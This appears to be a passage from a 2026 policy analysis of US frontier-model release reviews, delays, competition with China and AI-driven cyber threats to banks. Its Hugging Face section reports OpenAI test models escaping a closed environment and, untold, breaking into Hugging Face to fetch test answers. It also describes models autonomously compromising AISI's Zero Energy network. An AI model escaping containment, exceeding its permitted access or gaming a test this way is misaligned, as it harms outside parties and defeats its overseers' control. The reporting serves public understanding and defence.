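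The GPT-5.6 case is better evidence for Sacks. Officials cited no export power. They asked OpenAI to limit the release while they built the framework the order required, so the unfinished voluntary process was partly why the release was restricted. OpenAI accepted terms it disliked because it thought they were the quickest way to a broad release. For about two weeks, the arrangement was close to the de facto licensing Sacks had described.

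His own position had become awkward. In May he had objected to a voluntary review that might one day work like a licence, and in June he defended a compulsory licence that no court or other agency had reviewed. He could say that he opposed routine approval of every model but not emergency action over a specific flaw. That view is coherent, but anyone who holds it needs to explain who decides what counts as an emergency.

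The confidential August framework should have helped settle whether the review is voluntary in practice. If the trouble in June came from the lack of a process, officials should have had less need for export controls and customer lists since then. If the review has become a licence, a company that skips it should expect a penalty. The best evidence that the review is still voluntary would be a company that declined it, released a powerful model on schedule, and kept its government contracts and foreign customers. A record of a company refusing officials' request for a delay would be almost as useful.

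A company that dislikes the process would be the most likely to provide such a case, but companies have reason to keep quiet. Industry representatives told Politico in June that they were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it imposed export controls on them. An adviser to several of the leading developers said they were "walking on eggshells". If every company takes part, it could be because they find the review acceptable or because they are afraid to refuse.

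The framework's text might show what officials expect, but the administration withheld key documents even after reaching an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In July, CNBC reported that the companies' lists of trusted partners would now need explicit government approval, though an official denied this, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the August framework voluntary "in name only". In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered.

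Conner also asked whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. But the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by the start of December, so any such restriction did not last for that model.

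### Which releases slipped

By October, officials had reviewed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best-documented review is that of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Sam Altman confirmed the review and called it a "productive process". He said of the fact that it was voluntary, "But we of course did it." The article gives the 30-day limit but not how long the review took.

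OpenAI was already holding Astra back for its own reasons. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the level at which its safety rules require stronger protection. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed development, expanded testing and told the White House that the release would be late. A full 30-day review ending on 3 September would have started on 4 August, the day officials showed companies the framework, so most or all of the review probably ran alongside work OpenAI was doing anyway. If the May draft's 90-day period had started on the same date, even OpenAI's partners might have had to wait until 2 November.

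The table separates the interruptions that officials caused from those that companies chose.

| Model | What happened | Who caused the wait | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Offline from 12 June to 1 July | Commerce Department, by export controls | 19 days |
| Mythos 5 | Offline from 12 June; some US organisations regained it on 26 June | Commerce Department, by export controls | 14 days for those organisations, longer for others |
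| GPT-5.6 | Limited preview on 26 June, public on 9 July | OpenAI, at the government's request | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Slowdown announced on 7 August, released on 3 September | OpenAI, under its own safety rules | Unknown; 27 days from announcement to release |
| Anthropic's next model | Delay announced on 30 November | Anthropic | Six weeks, possibly more |

The 13 days for GPT-5.6 may overstate the government's effect, because OpenAI had expected some kind of staged release and was still testing during the preview. They could also understate it if the earlier talks had already delayed the launch. Holmberg (2026) writes in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that OpenAI postponed the rollout after the government raised security concerns.

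Anthropic itself chose the longest delay with a stated length. It postponed its next model by six weeks to improve its protections, and Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). That delay is hard to attribute to a government review, although companies may also choose caution partly because they remember what happened to Fable.

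None of these delays can be traced to the finished review. Officials caused the first three before the framework existed, and the companies chose the other two. So far, the delay Sacks predicted has not happened under the 30-day version, which he had accepted. Nobody has tested his objection to 90 days, but the dates for Astra suggest that he was right to push for a shorter window.

### The lead over China

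In late June Khan said the administration's actions had produced "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that those actions threatened to slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. Within two weeks Fable and GPT-5.6 were available to the public. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and OpenAI released Astra two days later. Including Fable 5 in June, the two companies had released four frontier models in 86 days.

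The best Chinese models were still some months behind the American leaders in December. If the gap is six months, a 13-day wait like the one for GPT-5.6 would use up about 7% of it, and a 90-day wait half. Either delay would narrow the American lead in released models, but not in research.

Review may still have had some effect on the lead. The gap of some months could have been a little wider without the events of June, and release dates don't show how many foreign customers chose a Chinese model because they no longer trusted American supply. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote after the withdrawal of Fable that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". That risk comes much more from the export controls, which cut off existing customers without notice, than from a review that ends before a model has any customers.

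The review also leaves out open competitors. It applies only to closed models, which their developers keep under tight control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Many of the strongest Chinese models are open, and an American review could not delay them in any case. If Anthropic's tests were sound, anyone who lost access to Fable in June could have used Kimi K2.7 to find the same vulnerabilities that had alarmed Amazon.

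## Whether AI-led attacks threaten the banks

By December, part of Bessent's fear for the banks had proved justified. Two models could take over a carefully secured test network without human help, and attackers were using AI more often. But the publicly named victims were governments and a technology company, and there is no public evidence that an AI-led attack has interrupted American payments.

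### What the newest models can do

After Mythos completed the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s simulated attack on a weakly defended network in April, the institute built harder simulations. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest one.

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional research company. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Unlike in earlier simulations, the designers did not plant a weakness for the models to find. The models started without a login to the company's systems. Their only instruction was to obtain password data that would give them control of the research department's computers.

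According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs at the test, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A hundred attempts at the median price would cost $16,800, so the price would not deter a criminal group that could get the model without its safeguards.

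The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the people who built the test had not expected a model to solve it until next year, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

The test differed from an attack on a real bank in several ways. The first column of the table gives the test conditions listed in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The other two columns are judgements, because the institute did not test a bank.

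| Condition in the test | At a large, well-defended bank | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| The institute switched off the models' safeguards | An attacker would have to get round them or use a model without any | Made the attack easier |
| Automated protection ran, but nobody responded to alarms | Staff watch for intruders day and night | Made the attack easier |
| A setup error let the models reach internal systems directly | An attacker would first have to get inside | Made the attack easier |
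| Some Windows security features were off, and the patches dated from before September | The bank would probably have the features on and newer patches | Made the attack easier |
| The network was small and tidy and used no cloud services | Thousands of computers, old software and many outside suppliers | Unclear, because a bigger network is harder to search but has more ways in |
| No human helped the models | Skilled criminals could guide them | Made the attack harder |

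The test's most important limitation is probably that it had no defenders. A bank's security staff would have most of a day to notice a typical GPT-6.2 Astra attack and disconnect the affected computers, but the test did not measure how often they would succeed. Because of the setup error, the test also shows little about whether the models could have broken in from the internet.

The result is more worrying for a bank whose network an attacker has already entered, perhaps by tricking an employee into giving up a password. Zero Energy followed many of the practices that experts recommend for containing an intruder, but those practices did not stop either model. An intruder who controlled a bank's computers would still have to get past other checks to steal money, such as a second employee's approval for large transfers, but would not have to get past them to cause an outage.

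The institute described its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a bigger budget or a human guide might improve them. It also said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models have "Critical" cyber abilities. OpenAI uses that label for a model that can, without human help, either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. Zero Energy is good evidence of the second ability but weaker evidence of the first.

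For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave the model real software and hardware to attack. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. The ratings are only a rough guide, since GPT-6 Astra did worse on Medium challenges (30%) than on Hard ones. Still, it failed against some real targets, even though it had beaten the institute's best simulation every time it finished.

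### What happened at Hugging Face in July

The best-documented case of AI models breaking into a real company was an accident. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, in a closed environment and with their safeguards reduced. The models escaped onto the internet, according to OpenAI (2026). They then inferred that the model-sharing site Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and, without being told to attack the company, broke into its systems to get them.

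AI's part in the break-in is well established. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had got into its systems, but did not yet know whose agent it was. OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later and named two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype that did most of the damage. In a later technical report, OpenAI wrote that the models had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The security company CrowdStrike helped check the report's main findings.

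OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about models in the same kind of test, and the staff on call said there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July responders found that models had taken over an internal service. They shut it down and added protections, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The next day models reached the internet through a different flaw. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the break-in at Hugging Face ended.

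A bank could make the same mistake. Its tools may raise the right alarm, but someone still has to recognise how serious the threat is and be willing to interrupt important work. Hugging Face responded better, as its staff and their own AI tools detected the intruder and stopped it. This suggests that active defenders can limit the damage even when they don't prevent the break-in. Hugging Face lets strangers upload files for its computers to process, so its systems are exposed in a way that a payment system normally isn't.

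GPT-5.6 Sol took part in this attack but later failed every attempt at Zero Energy. A model that cannot beat a hardened network may therefore still be dangerous to an ordinary company, particularly when it works with a stronger model.

The review in the June order would probably not have prevented the incident. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype, and the review window is counted back from a planned release. The other model was a version of GPT-5.6, which officials had already tested and asked OpenAI to hold back. The danger came from OpenAI's own testing, which the order does not regulate.

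Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI's, had reached real-world systems during security tests over the summer. Most of the models had used basic methods, such as logging in with exposed passwords.

### How criminals and governments are using AI

For several months after Mythos appeared, software companies issued patches at record rates, but officials did not see a comparable rise in attacks, Martin reported in September. At the start of November, experts still had not seen attackers exploit flaws as fast as new ones were being found, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

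Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says organisations in several sectors had reported attackers using AI tools originally built to test defences, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency added that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses.

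These statements are consistent if attackers are mainly using AI to exploit old weaknesses faster. They would then launch more AI-assisted attacks without needing the many newly discovered flaws. That would also change which defences matter, because early access to a frontier model helps a bank find unknown flaws, but a bank doesn't need it to patch a server or replace a stolen password.

Geo News reports that the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department have recently suffered AI-assisted attacks. The NCSC did not name the sectors that had reported incidents, so banks could be among them.

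### The breach at the Treasury

On 24 November the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) disclosed that an intruder had entered "a limited subset of its systems". The agency took some systems offline as a precaution. FinCEN collects banks' reports of suspicious activity (Trapnell, 2026, *Treasury's financial crime unit hit by cyber intrusion*). A thief who obtained those reports could learn which customers the banks suspect of crimes.

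A FinCEN spokesperson said there was no sign of a breach of the database that holds the banks' reports or of the one that records who owns companies (Greig, 2026, *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*). The known harm was disruption. FinCEN extended deadlines for organisations affected by the outage and asked banks to call a hotline if they needed to get a report to law enforcement.

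FinCEN's notice did not mention AI, and no hackers had claimed the attack. Greig pointed out that officials had blamed Chinese state-backed groups for breaking into the Treasury in 2024 and 2025, before Mythos existed. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (2026) counts the breach among AI-powered attacks but cites no evidence that AI was involved. The breach is embarrassing for Bessent, whose department leads the clearinghouse, but it does not support his warning about AI.

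FinCEN also does not move money between banks. An intruder there could harm investigations and people's privacy without affecting Fedwire, whose failure Bessent feared most.

### What the regulators told Congress

Four bank regulators appeared before the House Financial Services Committee on 1 December. Pete Sessions, a Republican congressman from Texas, asked them about attacks on government databases, so their answers were mostly about their own computers.

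Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, said that his agency had hired a new head of information security and was looking critically at its public websites. He said it also relies on the cybersecurity resources of the Treasury, whose FinCEN bureau had been breached a week earlier. John Crews of the National Credit Union Administration said that his agency's security audits had gone well and that it wanted more money for cybersecurity. Travis Hill of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation said his agency was "very focused" on changing threats.

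Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, came closest to discussing the banks' own defences. She said the Fed worked closely with banks to understand how they used AI models to "identify and patch any vulnerabilities that exist", which is the use Bessent had in mind. FedScoop's account of the hearing includes no figures for how many flaws the banks had found or how long they took to fix them.

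Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, doubted that the regulators were taking the threat seriously enough. Their answers don't show whether she was right, since almost any agency could say it was vigilant and had hired good people.

FedScoop's account also mentions no AI-led attack on a bank. This is only slightly reassuring, because regulators seldom discuss attacks on individual banks in public. Although an outage of Fedwire would be impossible to hide, a thief could copy data from a small bank without anyone noticing for months.

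### Whether early access helped

There is little public evidence of what the clearinghouse has achieved. When the White House announced the clearinghouse in July, Claims Journal described its purpose but did not report any flaws it had found or patched. FedScoop's account of the December hearing does not mention the clearinghouse.

The software industry as a whole has been fixing more flaws. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said in early November that the volunteers and companies behind Linux had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month, and that major technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. He credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster. Some of those patches probably protect banks, but Horne did not connect them with the clearinghouse.

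Judging whether early access helps banks would require figures on how many serious flaws they fixed before a model's public release and how many of those flaws attackers later tried to exploit. A comparison with banks that had no early access would give stronger evidence. Neither the regulators' reported testimony nor the clearinghouse announcement includes such figures.

The Hugging Face incident offers indirect support. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test*, Hugging Face first tried to contain the attack with AI models whose safety restrictions got in the way, while the attacking models had no comparable limits. It then used open models that it ran itself. Afterwards, OpenAI gave the company access through its programme for trusted defenders. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal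 access to models makes software harder to secure.

That supports Bessent's view that defenders need strong models early. It also supports the criticism that a short list of partners leaves everyone else exposed, since Hugging Face wasn't in the programme when it needed help, even though it was a well-known AI company.

Attackers may benefit more from AI than defenders do, even with equal access to it. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an AI agent makes a hundred mistakes before it finds a way in. But a bank can't risk one bad repair, so it will want a person to approve an agent's work.

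### Whether the danger was overstated

There is a reasonable case that officials and companies exaggerated the threat. Seven months after Bessent told Americans to worry about their bank accounts, the attacks the NCSC has described exploit familiar weaknesses. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June that AI would transform cyberattacks within months, but Martin wrote in September that it was still unclear what form this would take.

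AI companies also profit from the fear of AI-led attacks. Calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound powerful, and a bank that fears an attack is likely to pay for protection. OpenAI ended its first statement on the Hugging Face incident by encouraging defenders to apply for access to its models.

But marketing cannot explain the institute's results. The institute sells no models, and the two Astra models succeeded in all 23 of their completed runs. It does depend on companies for early access, and because its job is to study AI risks, it has some interest in finding them. But neither interest would enable a model to get a password it could not otherwise get. The July incident was also bad publicity for OpenAI, which had to admit that its models had broken into another company after its staff had dismissed a warning.

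The sceptics have a stronger case about the harm so far than about what the models can do. Bessent was right that other models would soon match Mythos, and they have since passed it, but his fear for the payment system is still a forecast. The NCSC has made similar forecasts. In its annual review, it judged that AI was unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase the speed and scale of their attacks (NCSC, *The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). In *Cyber chief*, it warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

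The attacks may have lagged partly because criminals don't yet have the best models without safeguards. Open models performed about as well in AISI's cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, so if that gap holds, criminals could have an equally capable open model between January and April 2027. The gap could also widen. AISI cautioned that its finding did not predict whether open models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos and GPT-5.5, and the Astra models have since made another jump.
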